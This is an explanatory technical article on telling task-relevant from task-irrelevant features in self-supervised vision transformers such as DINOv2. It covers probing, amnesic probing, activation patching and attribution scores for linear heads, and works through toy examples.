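# Task-relevant and task-irrelevant features in self-supervised vision models

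## Self-supervised vision models, their features and three meanings of relevance

A self-supervised vision model is a neural network that learns from images without human labels. Its training task comes from the images themselves. For example, it may have to predict a hidden part of a picture from the rest, or give matching outputs for two crops of one photograph. After training, engineers feed the network new images and use its activations, the numbers it computes while processing them, for tasks it was not trained on, such as outlining objects, estimating distance or controlling a robot arm. A widely used example is Meta's DINOv2, which Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) presented as a general-purpose source of such activations. CLIP, another popular model, learns from images paired with captions, so it is not self-supervised in this strict sense.

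If one set of activations serves all of these tasks, some of it must be unnecessary for any given task. That part is hard to identify, partly because "the task uses this information" can mean several things.

### From image to tokens

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small square patches. Each patch is 14 pixels wide, so a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches. A linear layer turns the pixels of each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the Base-size model), and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The sum is a patch token. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, self-attention adds to every token a weighted mix of information from the others, and a small feedforward network transforms each token separately. By the last block, a patch token carries information about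 its own patch and the rest of the scene.

The model processes a class token together with the patch tokens. This token comes to hold a summary of the whole image and does not correspond to any one part of it.

Register tokens were introduced later to fix a problem with patch tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that about 2% of DINOv2's patch tokens had norms roughly ten times as large as the others, mostly in background areas with little detail. They trained simple classifiers on single tokens to compare the information in these outliers with that in ordinary patch tokens. On a dataset of aircraft, the classifier identified the right class 79.1% of the time from an outlier and 17.1% from an ordinary token. Outliers were less useful for predicting a token's position in the image, with 22.8% accuracy against 41.7%. The network had apparently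 been using uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues retrained it with a few extra tokens, called registers, that had no image position, and the outliers disappeared. With four registers and a class token, an image of 256 patches has 261 tokens.

Models usually discard the registers at the output, so later stages receive only the class token and the patch tokens. However, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) includes classifiers that also take the registers as input.

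### Learning without labels

DINOv2's training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Gradient descent updates only the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights.

One part of the training concerns whole images. The student and the teacher receive different crops of the same photograph, and a small extra network turns each class token into a list of scores, which a softmax converts into probabilities. The loss is −Σ p_t log p_s, where p_s and p_t are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and it falls as the student's distribution approaches the teacher's. Scardecchia (2025) explains in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* that in the original DINO recipe the teacher gets only large crops while the student also gets small ones, so the student has to infer the whole from a fragment. The recipe also shifts the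 colours of each crop at random and blurs it, which pushes the network towards outputs that do not depend on these changes in "style".

The other part of training hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher. The student has to reproduce the teacher's output at each hidden position, with a loss of the same form. Oquab and colleagues trained a network of 1.1 billion parameters this way on 142 million images, then distilled it into smaller models.

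DINOv3 uses the same recipe at a larger scale, with 6.7 billion parameters and 1,689 million images. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) found that image classification kept improving during training, but segmentation (labelling each part of an image) got worse after about 200,000 steps. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, measures the similarity between every pair of patch tokens in an image and penalises the student when these similarities drift from those of an earlier checkpoint. Whole-image and patch-level information can evidently improve or decay separately within one network.

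### One frozen model, many task heads

To use such a model, engineers usually freeze its weights and train a small task head on top. The simplest head is a single linear layer. It computes Y = AWᵀ, where A is the matrix of activations, with one row per token, and W is the matrix of the head's weights, with one row per output. A classification head typically takes the class token, and a segmentation head takes the patch tokens. Darcet and colleagues put three linear heads on a frozen DINOv2 without registers. They reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet classification, a mean overlap of 46.6% with the correct regions on the ADE20k segmentation benchmark, and an error of 0.378 on NYUd depth estimation.

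A linear head that segments animals might have one output, a score for whether a patch is part of an animal. This score is the dot product of the patch's token with a weight vector w, so moving the token in any direction perpendicular to w does not change the score. In a 768-dimensional space, there are 767 independent directions perpendicular to w. A head with more outputs responds to more directions, but any linear head with fewer than 768 outputs still does not respond to some.

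Different tasks also require different features. Animal segmentation should produce the same outline at noon and at dusk, while depth estimation can use shadows. *DINOLight* (2026) uses DINOv2's activations to even out the lighting in a photograph. A frozen model that held only the features needed for segmentation would be of little use for the other two tasks.

The surplus also includes prominent features. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, fed white noise to several models and found a few directions that formed smooth spatial patterns even though the input had none. On natural photographs, these directions held much of the variance in the final layer's keys, the vectors that self-attention uses to compare tokens. In the Base models, they made up 8% of all directions but held 53% of the variance in DINOv2, and made up 2% but held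 65% in DINOv3. Scaling these directions down improved a method that finds objects by grouping similar patches. On the VOC07 dataset, the share of images in which it located an object correctly rose from 47.7% to 65.4% for DINOv2 and from 42.5% to 68.1% for DINOv3.

So a direction can account for much of the activity in a model without helping with a task. These directions are still relevant to finding objects because they interfere with it, and changing them changed the result a lot. They may not interfere with a trained head, though. The grouping method has no head and weighs every direction equally, whereas a linear head can learn to give a nuisance direction no weight.

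### Why single neurons will not do

Examining the 768 coordinates of a token, the "neurons", one at a time is a poor way to separate used features from unused ones. Neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated patterns. The coordinates also have no special standing for a linear head, since rotating the activations and the head's weights together changes the neurons but leaves the outputs exactly the same. And one feature per neuron would limit the model to 768 features, while a 768-dimensional space has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

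Many researchers therefore work from the Linear Representation Hypothesis. On this view each activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large stock, and those directions are the features. In symbols,

A ≈ ZD.

Each row of A is one token's activation. D is the dictionary, with one feature direction per row. Z holds the strength of each feature in each token. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns Z and D together by minimising the squared difference between A and ZD, while keeping all strengths non-negative and only a few per token above zero. Older ways of approximating A by ZD include k-means (one feature per token), principal component analysis (a few perpendicular directions, ranked by variance) and non-negative matrix factorisation (no negative values).

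To see what the autoencoder does with a single token, suppose tokens have three coordinates instead of 768 and the dictionary has four features.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's score | Strength kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2 |
| Outline | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shadow | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 1.0 | 1 |
| Grass | (0, 0, 1) | −0.4 | 0 |

The names are only for convenience. Features in a real dictionary come unnamed, and people name them after looking at the images on which each feature is strong.

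The token is (2.0, 1.6, −0.5), from a patch of fur in the shade. The encoder computes a score for each feature, keeps the two highest and sets the rest to zero. Here the two it keeps are 2 for fur and 1 for shadow, so the decoder adds twice the fur direction to the shadow direction and gets (2.0, 1.6, −0.6). The reconstruction error is the token minus this result, or (0, 0, 0.1). The first coordinate's value of 2.0 consists of 1.2 from fur and 0.8 from shadow, and nobody could separate the two contributions by looking at that neuron alone.

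In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, with 8 active per token, which reproduces over 88% of the variance in the model's activations. Because ordinary sparse autoencoders find different features from one training run to the next, they required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Their results led them to doubt their starting hypothesis that activations are sparse combinations of nearly perpendicular directions, since the activations were partly dense and the directions were less close to perpendicular than the hypothesis predicts. Features in this sense are useful for describing the model's activations, but whether they are natural parts of the model remains open.

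### Decodable, weighted, or able to change the output

Suppose the animal segmenter runs on a frozen model and somebody asks whether it uses lighting. A "yes" could mean three different things.

The weakest meaning of relevance is that lighting is decodable, meaning that a classifier trained for the purpose can recover it from the activations. In the toy case, the dot product of the token and the probe (0.8, −0.6, 0) is 0.64 with the shadow and 0 without it. This test does not involve the segmentation head.

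A stronger claim is that the head gives the feature weight. Suppose the head has weight vector w = (0.6, 1, 0.8) and labels a patch "animal" when the score exceeds 1. The shaded token scores 2.4. The dot product of w with the fur direction is 1.16, and with the shadow direction it is exactly 0. Fur at strength 2 therefore contributes 2.32, shadow contributes nothing, and the remaining 0.08 comes from the reconstruction error, which no feature in the dictionary accounts for. Inspecting individual neurons would wrongly suggest that shadow affects the score, because shadow raises the first neuron, which has a weight of 0.6. Shadow's effect on the third neuron cancels that contribution.

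The third claim is that changing the feature changes the task's output. Setting shadow to zero in the toy token leaves the score at 2.4. The second and third claims agree here, as they must when we edit one feature just before a linear head and measure the raw score. In other cases they can disagree. If shadow had a weight of 0.1, removing it would lower the score from 2.5 to 2.4 but leave the label "animal" unchanged, so the third claim would be true of the score but not of the label. A head can also have a large weight on a feature that almost never occurs in the images at hand, so that removing the feature rarely changes the output. And a change made several blocks earlier passes through all the later blocks before it reaches the head, whose weights don't show how those blocks alter it.

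*PI-Light* (2026) includes a small comparison of DINOv2's last-layer activations for a few renderings of a scene. The cosine similarity was 0.97 to 0.98 when only the lighting differed, but dropped to 0.90 when the lighting stayed the same and the image content degraded. This is consistent with DINOv2's training, which includes random colour changes. The activations may still contain information about lighting, because a cosine of 0.97 leaves an angle of about 14 degrees, and a probe can detect even a small difference if it is consistent.

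Fel and colleagues found features tied to illumination, some of which were active only on the register tokens. A segmentation head that takes only patch tokens doesn't use these register-only features, even though they are present in the model's output, so editing them there cannot change the mask. Editing the registers a few blocks earlier could change it, because self-attention can still carry information from them to the patches.

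Relighting the photograph itself is a different experiment. A lower sun changes not only the shadows but also the visible texture of the fur and the contrast along the animal's edge. If the mask changes, the segmenter is sensitive to lighting in the everyday sense, but it is still unknown which feature was responsible.

Making information more decodable does not guarantee better task performance. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a version of Gram anchoring that starts from a DINO checkpoint. In a Base-size model, the method made patch tokens much better for matching the same point across two views, while the decodability of appearance changed little and without a consistent direction. In a Large model, appearance became more decodable in the deep layers, but matching did not consistently improve.

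For these reasons, "task-relevant" is best used only for the third claim, and it needs to be stated with the head, the dataset and the kind of change. A feature that is irrelevant to one animal segmenter under one edit may matter to another.

### Necessary features and sufficient sets

Even the third claim can be misunderstood. A feature is necessary if the task fails when only that feature is removed. A set of features is sufficient if the task still succeeds when all other features are removed.

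A second toy token, from the edge of the animal, has fur at strength 2 and outline at strength 1. The head's dot product with the outline direction is 1.24, so the token scores 2.32 + 1.24 = 3.56. With the threshold at 1, the head still classifies the token as an animal if we remove fur, which leaves 1.24, or outline, which leaves 2.32. Neither feature is necessary, and each is sufficient without the other. An experimenter who removed features one at a time would correctly report that neither removal changes the classification, while one who kept them one at a time would correctly report that a single feature is enough. If we raise the threshold to 3, both features become necessary and neither is sufficient alone, although the model, the dictionary and the head's weights are unchanged.

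A small sufficient set therefore does not show that the features outside it are useless for the task, since they may carry the same information. Lighting can be relevant or irrelevant, depending on the training data. If every animal in the segmenter's training photographs is in the shade, shadow becomes a good cue for "animal". Shadow could then be sufficient on those photographs and unnecessary wherever fur is also visible, but it could cause errors on pictures of shade with no animal in it.

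## Why information that can be read out may not be used

A probe is a classifier that tests for decodable information. To probe DINOv2 for lighting, researchers would label patches of photographs as sunlit or shaded, run the photographs through the model, fit a linear classifier to the tokens and measure its accuracy on new photographs. They would then compare that accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If 60% of the patches are sunlit, a probe with 62% accuracy has decoded almost no information about lighting.

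High accuracy in reading out a property does not show that the model uses it, because the test does not involve the task head.

### A network that ignores its own sums

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. It has three hidden units, each a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. For the input (1, 2, 5), the arithmetic is as follows.

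| Hidden unit | Weights on the inputs | Value | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1, 1) | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 8, which is correct. Units A and C have output weights of zero, so they don't affect the output. But A always equals the sum of the first two numbers and C always equals the third, so a probe on either unit would be right every time. Someone who saw those results might conclude that the network adds the first two numbers in A and then adds the third from C. This explanation is wrong, even though it predicts the correct output for every input.

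We can find the mistake by intervening on the network. Suppose we take unit A's value for the input (4, 5, 6), which is 9, and copy it into A while the network is processing (1, 2, 5). If the network added A and C, it would now output 14, but it still outputs 8. If we instead copy unit B's value for (4, 5, 6), which is 15, into B, the output changes to 15. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

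They also compared the two methods on BERT, a language model, after training it to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Probes could recover the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location they tested, but with interchange interventions they found only a few locations where it affected the answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) similarly reports a probe accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, an image-and-text model, although interventions had by far their clearest effect around layer 5.

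### Removing the information

Researchers can test whether a model uses information by deleting it and checking whether task performance drops. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed this idea for BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They train a linear probe for a property, then project the activations so that the probe can no longer detect it. For a probe with a single direction u of length 1, the projection replaces each activation h with h − (h·u)u.

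For example, the shadow probe (0.8, −0.6, 0) gives the animal segmenter's shaded fur token, (2.0, 1.6, −0.5), a reading of 0.64. Subtracting 0.64 times the probe's direction leaves (1.488, 1.984, −0.5), which has a reading of 0, the same as that fur in sunlight. But the token's third coordinate is still −0.5, and in sunlight it would be 0, so a new probe could detect the shadow there. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in which they train another probe on the projected activations, project again, and repeat until a probe is at most about one point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

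Projection can also cause damage unrelated to the property. In the toy example, the head gives shadow no weight, yet projection raises the head's score from 2.4 to about 2.48 because the probe's direction differs from the shadow feature's direction and overlaps slightly with the head's weights. INLP may remove hundreds of directions, so these side effects can add up.

As a control, Elazar and colleagues remove the same number of random directions as they removed to delete the property. If that hurts performance on the task just as much, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property for the task. They also give the model the correct labels for the deleted property, retrain the output layer and check whether performance recovers. If it does not, the deletion removed other information too.

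The experiment applied the method to BERT's final activations, which have 768 dimensions. The model had to predict words that were visible in its input, and its accuracy was 94% before anything was removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
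| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes could predict where phrases began and ended, but deleting this information did not lower accuracy. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered it by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random removal. The result for grammatical dependency is much harder to interpret, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the activation, and random removal lowered accuracy nearly as much. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the task, although six is too few to rule one out.

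The control proved essential when *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the three grammatical properties. With INLP, removing random directions now did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the properties, dependency and fine part of speech. The paper then tested two methods that needed to remove only 41 directions for dependency, instead of several hundred. Word accuracy fell to 79.5% with mean projection, which removes the differences between class averages, and to 86.8% with LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property. Removing 41 random directions left it at about 94%. So the model does use dependency information, but the apparent drop in accuracy from removing it shrinks from 87 points to 15 or 7, depending on the method.

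When removing information has no effect, this also doesn't prove that the model ignores it. These methods delete only what a linear classifier can find at one layer, and Elazar and colleagues found that later layers recovered some of the deleted information. They also found that removing phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers had some effect on its accuracy at predicting a hidden word. The model may have finished using this information before the last layer.

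Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested the method on a task where the right answer was known. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply a bracket was nested and how far it was from its partner. Removing the directions that encoded nesting depth had no effect on the harder versions of the task. Removing a few distance directions had almost no effect, while removing the same number of random directions did substantial harm. The models relied on attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Blocking that link cut accuracy by 97 points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. Although the models did not need the nesting and distance directions, editing the queries and keys that attention compares showed that these directions partly determined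 where attention went.

Editing a sparse autoencoder's features follows the same logic as amnesic probing, but the directions come from a dictionary instead of a probe.

### Tokens in a model that counts

The language experiments show that information can be decodable without affecting the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same in a vision transformer. They also found tokens that changed the output even though probes recovered little from them.

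Huang and Chang used a ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional tokens. It had been trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, so it was not self-supervised. They trained it further to count black shapes, using 1,000 synthetic images, 100 for each count from 1 to 10, with a quarter held out for testing. The shapes were squares that filled one patch and rectangles that filled three, so every patch was either completely black or empty. After 225 passes through the training images, the model counted perfectly on both the training and the test images.

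They then patched activations between pairs of images. In the simplest pair, one image had a square and a rectangle, and the other had only the square. Copying the rectangle's tokens into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. Copying empty patches over the rectangle in the two-object run changed the answer from 2 to 1, again only in the early layers. Both results are as expected if the early layers mostly describe what is in each patch.

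The square has the same position and pixels in both images, so copying its token from one run to the other does not add or remove an object. But in the middle layers, copying the token from the two-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. The information that changed the answer must have reached the square's token from the rest of the image through self-attention.

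Huang and Chang trained linear probes at every layer to predict the total count from a single token. In the middle layers, where patching the square changed the answer, probes on object tokens were still inaccurate. Their accuracy passed 90% only in the final layers, where patching those tokens no longer had any effect. Probes on the class token were over 90% accurate by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

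Copying tokens has a more limited effect in images with more objects. Huang and Chang copied tokens from an image with one rectangle and three squares into a run on an image with only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's tokens raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (numbered from 0 to 11) and had no effect from layer 9 onwards. Adding one square's token raised the answer to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but only to 2 at layer 8, and again had no effect later. Copying the rectangle with any two squares never produced 4, the correct count for the source image. In a three-object test, copying two squares raised the answer from 2 to the full count of 3 at layers 6 to 9. The general pattern held across 20 pairs of images. Object tokens in the middle layers seem to carry rough information about the count, which moves the answer towards the source image's count but often doesn't reach it.

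Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers is still moving information from the object tokens to the class token, and that by the final layers the answer is fixed in the class token. This is partly expected if the head reads only the class token, because object tokens then cannot affect the answer after the last block. The rectangle's influence had already vanished at layer 9, which is more informative because later layers could still have used it.

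The study covers one trained model on very simple images, but it exposes a weakness in an assumption behind amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues argue that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. This follows only if the probe can extract everything the rest of the network can. A linear probe on one token cannot combine several tokens or apply the nonlinear steps of later blocks, so its poor performance on a middle layer is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

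### Object membership in DINOv2

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, ran a comparable experiment on a self-supervised model, training probes to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. The best probe on DINOv2-Large was right 90.2% of the time, against 72.6% for always answering "different". This probe compares the two tokens using a learned form of dot product, and it clearly outperformed a probe that only adds up separate scores for each token.

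To test whether the information matters, Li and colleagues took the part of each token that the probe uses at layer 18 and shuffled it among the image's patches. Segmentation by object type fell from 44.1% to 39.2% mean overlap with the correct regions, and segmentation of individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675.

These drops suggest that object membership causes good segmentation, but Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. They retrained the segmentation heads after the shuffle, so the experiment measures how well a new head can do with damaged activations, not what an existing head was using. They also give no figures for shuffling a random part of the same size, so some of the drop could come from any disturbance to the tokens.

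The probe's accuracy also doesn't show what kind of signal it has detected. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) found that two patches of the same object are less likely to register as belonging together the further apart they are. A weaker part of the signal does not fade with distance and tracks the object's class. Because much of the signal concerns nearby patches, readers could easily mistake a score near 90% for evidence that the model represents where each object begins and ends.

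### What a probe does establish

A successful probe shows that a certain kind of classifier can extract the property. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why the kind of classifier matters. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but a simple classifier can use only the original. They therefore measure usable information for a chosen family of classifiers V, such as all linear ones:

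I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

Here Y is the property, R is the activation, and H_V is the uncertainty about Y that remains with the best classifier in V. The classifier receives R as input only in the second term. If Y is lighting and V contains only linear classifiers, the difference measures how much information about lighting a linear head could extract from the activations.

Hewitt and colleagues also measure how much the activations add to a simpler source of information. They train one probe on the simpler source alone and another on that source and the activations together, then subtract the first score from the second. For lighting, the simpler source could be the average brightness of each patch. If adding DINOv2's tokens did not improve the score, we would learn little about DINOv2 from the probe.

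For a self-supervised model, availability is often the right thing to measure. DINOv2 has no segmentation or depth output until somebody trains a head, so before then we can't test whether those tasks use a feature. An engineer choosing between models, or between layers of one model, needs to know what a new head could learn. A linear head on a frozen model is itself a linear probe, and Oquab and colleagues took DINOv2's good results with such heads to mean that "the underlying information is readily available". In the counting model, for example, the final-layer object tokens no longer affected the answer, but a new head could still read the count from them.

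The head should be trained and tested on the tokens it will use. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) studied the common practice of decoding individual patch tokens in image classifiers. In some models the resulting maps matched the contents of the image, but in others they were inverted or unrelated to it.

Probes can also help locate a failure. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested image question-answering systems on simple tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap. It reports that linear probes on the image encoders, CLIP and the similar SigLIP, did much better than the complete systems. The information was available to the language models, but they failed to turn it into correct answers. Neither encoder is strictly self-supervised, but the same diagnosis works for DINOv2. If a probe succeeds and the full system fails, it is sensible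 to try retraining the later stages before replacing the vision model.

A probe cannot establish what information a trained head or robot policy uses. For a linear head, inspecting the weights is a more direct way to find out.

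## Calculating a feature's contribution to a linear task head

A linear head's output is a sum of contributions from the features and the reconstruction error, so anyone with the head's weights and the dictionary can calculate every term. Fel and colleagues used this calculation to rank the features of their DINOv2 dictionary for classification, segmentation and depth estimation.

### From weights to a score

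Replacing A with its approximation ZD in the head's formula, Y = AWᵀ, gives

Y ≈ (ZD)Wᵀ = Z(DWᵀ) = ZW′.

The matrix W′ = DWᵀ has one row per feature and one column per output. Its entry W′ᵢⱼ is the dot product of feature i's direction with the head's weights for output j. This number is the feature's alignment with the output, and it does not depend on any image.

On a single token, feature i adds ZᵢW′ᵢⱼ to output j. Averaging over all tokens in a dataset, which the letter E denotes, gives the importance score:

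E(Zᵢ)W′ᵢⱼ.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* writes the formula slightly differently, defining concept importance as a vector φ = E(Z)W′. This product sums over all the features, so φ has one entry per output rather than one per feature, and it equals the average output that the dictionary predicts. The paper notes that scores for individual features come from E(Z) and the matching rows of W′, so the score for one feature is a single term of the sum.

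In the toy animal segmenter, the shaded token had fur at strength 2 and shadow at 1, and the edge token had fur at 2 and outline at 1. The mean strengths over these two tokens are 2 for fur, 0.5 for outline and 0.5 for shadow, and the alignments are 1.16, 1.24 and 0 respectively. Multiplying each mean strength by its alignment gives scores of 2.32 for fur, 0.62 for outline and 0 for shadow. Their sum, φ, is 2.94, but φ alone doesn't show that most of it came from fur. The head's true average output is 2.98, and the difference of 0.04 comes from the reconstruction error.

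The score doesn't depend on the length of a feature's direction, because doubling its length halves the feature's strength. A feature's contribution to a given output also has the same sign on every token, since strengths are never negative. The score does depend on the output's units, so comparisons across tasks need some rescaling. For example, a contribution of 6.0 to a classifier's score is not comparable to a contribution of 6.0 metres to a depth head's output.

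DINO's ImageNet classifier takes the class token concatenated with the average of the patch tokens, so it has two sets of weights for each class. A feature therefore has one alignment for the patches and another for the class token, and its contribution is the sum of two products, one for each alignment. Scoring each patch and then averaging the scores would give the same result as averaging the patches first, so the averaging doesn't complicate the calculation.

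### An illustration with rabbits and foxes

The following example uses made-up numbers. A head has one output for "rabbit" and one for "fox", and the dictionary has three features.

| Feature | Mean strength | Alignment: rabbit | Alignment: fox | Score: rabbit | Score: fox | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ears | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Round tail | 0.1 | 4 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
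| Woodland | 2.0 | 3 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Sum (φ) | | | | 7.4 | 5.9 | 1.5 |

The woodland feature has the highest score for both classes, at 6.0, but it cannot change the choice between them because removing it lowers both outputs by the same amount on every token. Someone who ranked features by their rabbit score would put woodland first and might wrongly conclude that the head recognises rabbits by the scenery.

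The last column avoids this mistake by using the difference between the two alignments, which ranks long ears first and woodland last. The alignments compared have to be those for the classes in question, because woodland could still help to separate rabbits from goldfish if the head had a goldfish output with a low alignment to woodland.

The round tail's mean strength of 0.1 could mean that the feature is weakly present everywhere, or that it fires on 1 token in 100 at strength 10. In the second case, it adds 40 to the rabbit score and subtracts 10 from the fox score on that token, but its average contribution to the rabbit score is only 0.4. For a segmentation head, which scores each patch separately, adding 40 would almost certainly determine that patch's label. For a head that averages 256 patches, one such patch would raise the image's rabbit score by only about 0.16.

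DINOv2 has many features that are rarely active but strong when they are. Fel and colleagues plotted each feature's average strength when active against how often it was active, and found that rarely active features tended to be stronger. A feature's overall mean strength is the product of these two quantities, so they are easy to report separately. Doing so distinguishes a feature that matters a lot on a few images from one that matters slightly on all of them.

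Calculating contributions separately for each image is also useful. Fel, Boutin and colleagues did this in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) for a ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. They counted how often each feature was the most important one on an image, and how often the network classified those images correctly. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important feature in 90% of the images. A feature for piles of round, yellow objects was much less reliable, because the network was right on only 40% of the images where that feature was the most important. Peel texture also explained some errors, such as an orange that the network classified as a lemon.

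### Why several attribution methods agree

Attribution methods divide a network's output among its inputs. Researchers first applied most of them to pixels, but they work equally well on feature strengths. For example, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) dims random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel stays visible. Dimming random features instead gives a score for each feature.

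For a linear head, many of these methods reduce to the same expression. The table shows the result for one token, where z is the feature's strength and w′ is its alignment.

| Method | Calculation | Result for a linear head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Slope of the output as the feature's strength changes, times the strength | zw′ |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Average slope as all strengths grow from zero to their actual values, times the strength | zw′ |
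| Occlusion | Output with the feature minus output without it | zw′ |
| RISE | Average output under random dimming, with this feature at full strength | ½zw′ plus a constant |
| Gradient alone, or SmoothGrad | Slope, without the strength | w′ |
| VarGrad | Variance of the slope under small random changes | 0 |

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion agree because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. The slope at the actual token equals the average slope on the way there from zero, and removing the feature lowers the output by the slope times the strength. RISE gives different numbers but the same ranking, since its constant is the same for every feature. (The appendix of the 2023 paper by Fel, Boutin and colleagues prints an extra factor of ½ for integrated gradients. This must be a slip, because integrated gradients always add up to the output minus the output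 at the baseline, but it does not affect the ranking.)

The gradient alone measures how much the output changes per unit change in a feature, which differs from how much the feature contributes to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, one returning 1.05 times the money put in and the other 10 times. A spare dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000. A feature's alignment is like the rate of return, and its importance score is like the contribution.

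Ancona and colleagues also proved that if the model is linear, the scores of any set of features add up to the change in output from removing the whole set. No method that assigns each feature a single number can achieve this for sets of every size unless the model behaves linearly.

The agreement also depends on the zero baseline. Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), lets the user choose the baseline. For a linear function, the result is the weight times the difference between the input and its baseline (*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, 2024). If we used each feature's mean strength as its baseline, a feature with constant strength would score zero, which seems reasonable because it only adds a constant to the output. With a zero baseline, it can have a very high score. DINOv2's dictionary contains three features that are active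 across the whole dataset and encode whether a token is at the left, right or bottom of the image. Any constant part of their strength adds to their score when the baseline is zero.

Subtracting the mean makes every feature's average contribution zero, so anyone who uses a mean baseline should average the absolute or squared contributions instead.

### Deletion, insertion and the optimality theorem

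*Into the Rabbit Hull* describes its score as the optimal measure of importance for a linear head. This claim rests on a theorem from the 2023 paper by Fel, Boutin and colleagues, where "optimal" means scoring best on particular tests.

Petsiuk and colleagues designed the deletion and insertion tests for pixels. In the deletion test, they removed pixels from an image, most important first, and plotted the probability of the predicted class. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. In the insertion test, they started without the pixels and added them in the same order, so a good ranking should give a large area.

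Both tests require a replacement for the missing pixels, and a poor choice can distort the result. For example, a classifier may mistake an oval patch of image on a plain background for a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore began the insertion test with a heavily blurred image. For the deletion test, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often guess the contents of a small blurred region.

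Fel, Boutin and colleagues adapted the tests to features by setting strengths to zero. If a token's strengths equal the means in the rabbit example, its rabbit score starts at 7.4. Removing woodland, then long ears, then the round tail lowers the score to 1.4, 0.4 and 0. With straight lines between the points, the area under this curve is 5.5. Ranking by alignment alone would remove the round tail first, then woodland, then long ears. The score would fall to 7.0, 1.0 and 0, and the area would be 11.7.

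No removal order can do better than 5.5. In a linear head, removing a feature lowers the score by the same amount whatever else we have already removed, so removing the largest contributions first keeps the curve as low as possible at every step. The same argument applies to insertion, where adding woodland first gives scores of 6.0, 7.0 and 7.4 and the largest possible area. By the theorem, any method that ranks features in the order of their contributions zw′ gets the best possible result on both tests. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank features this way.

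A companion theorem covers a third test, μFidelity, which removes random sets of features and measures the correlation between each set's total score and the resulting drop in output. The correlation is exactly 1 for the same four methods.

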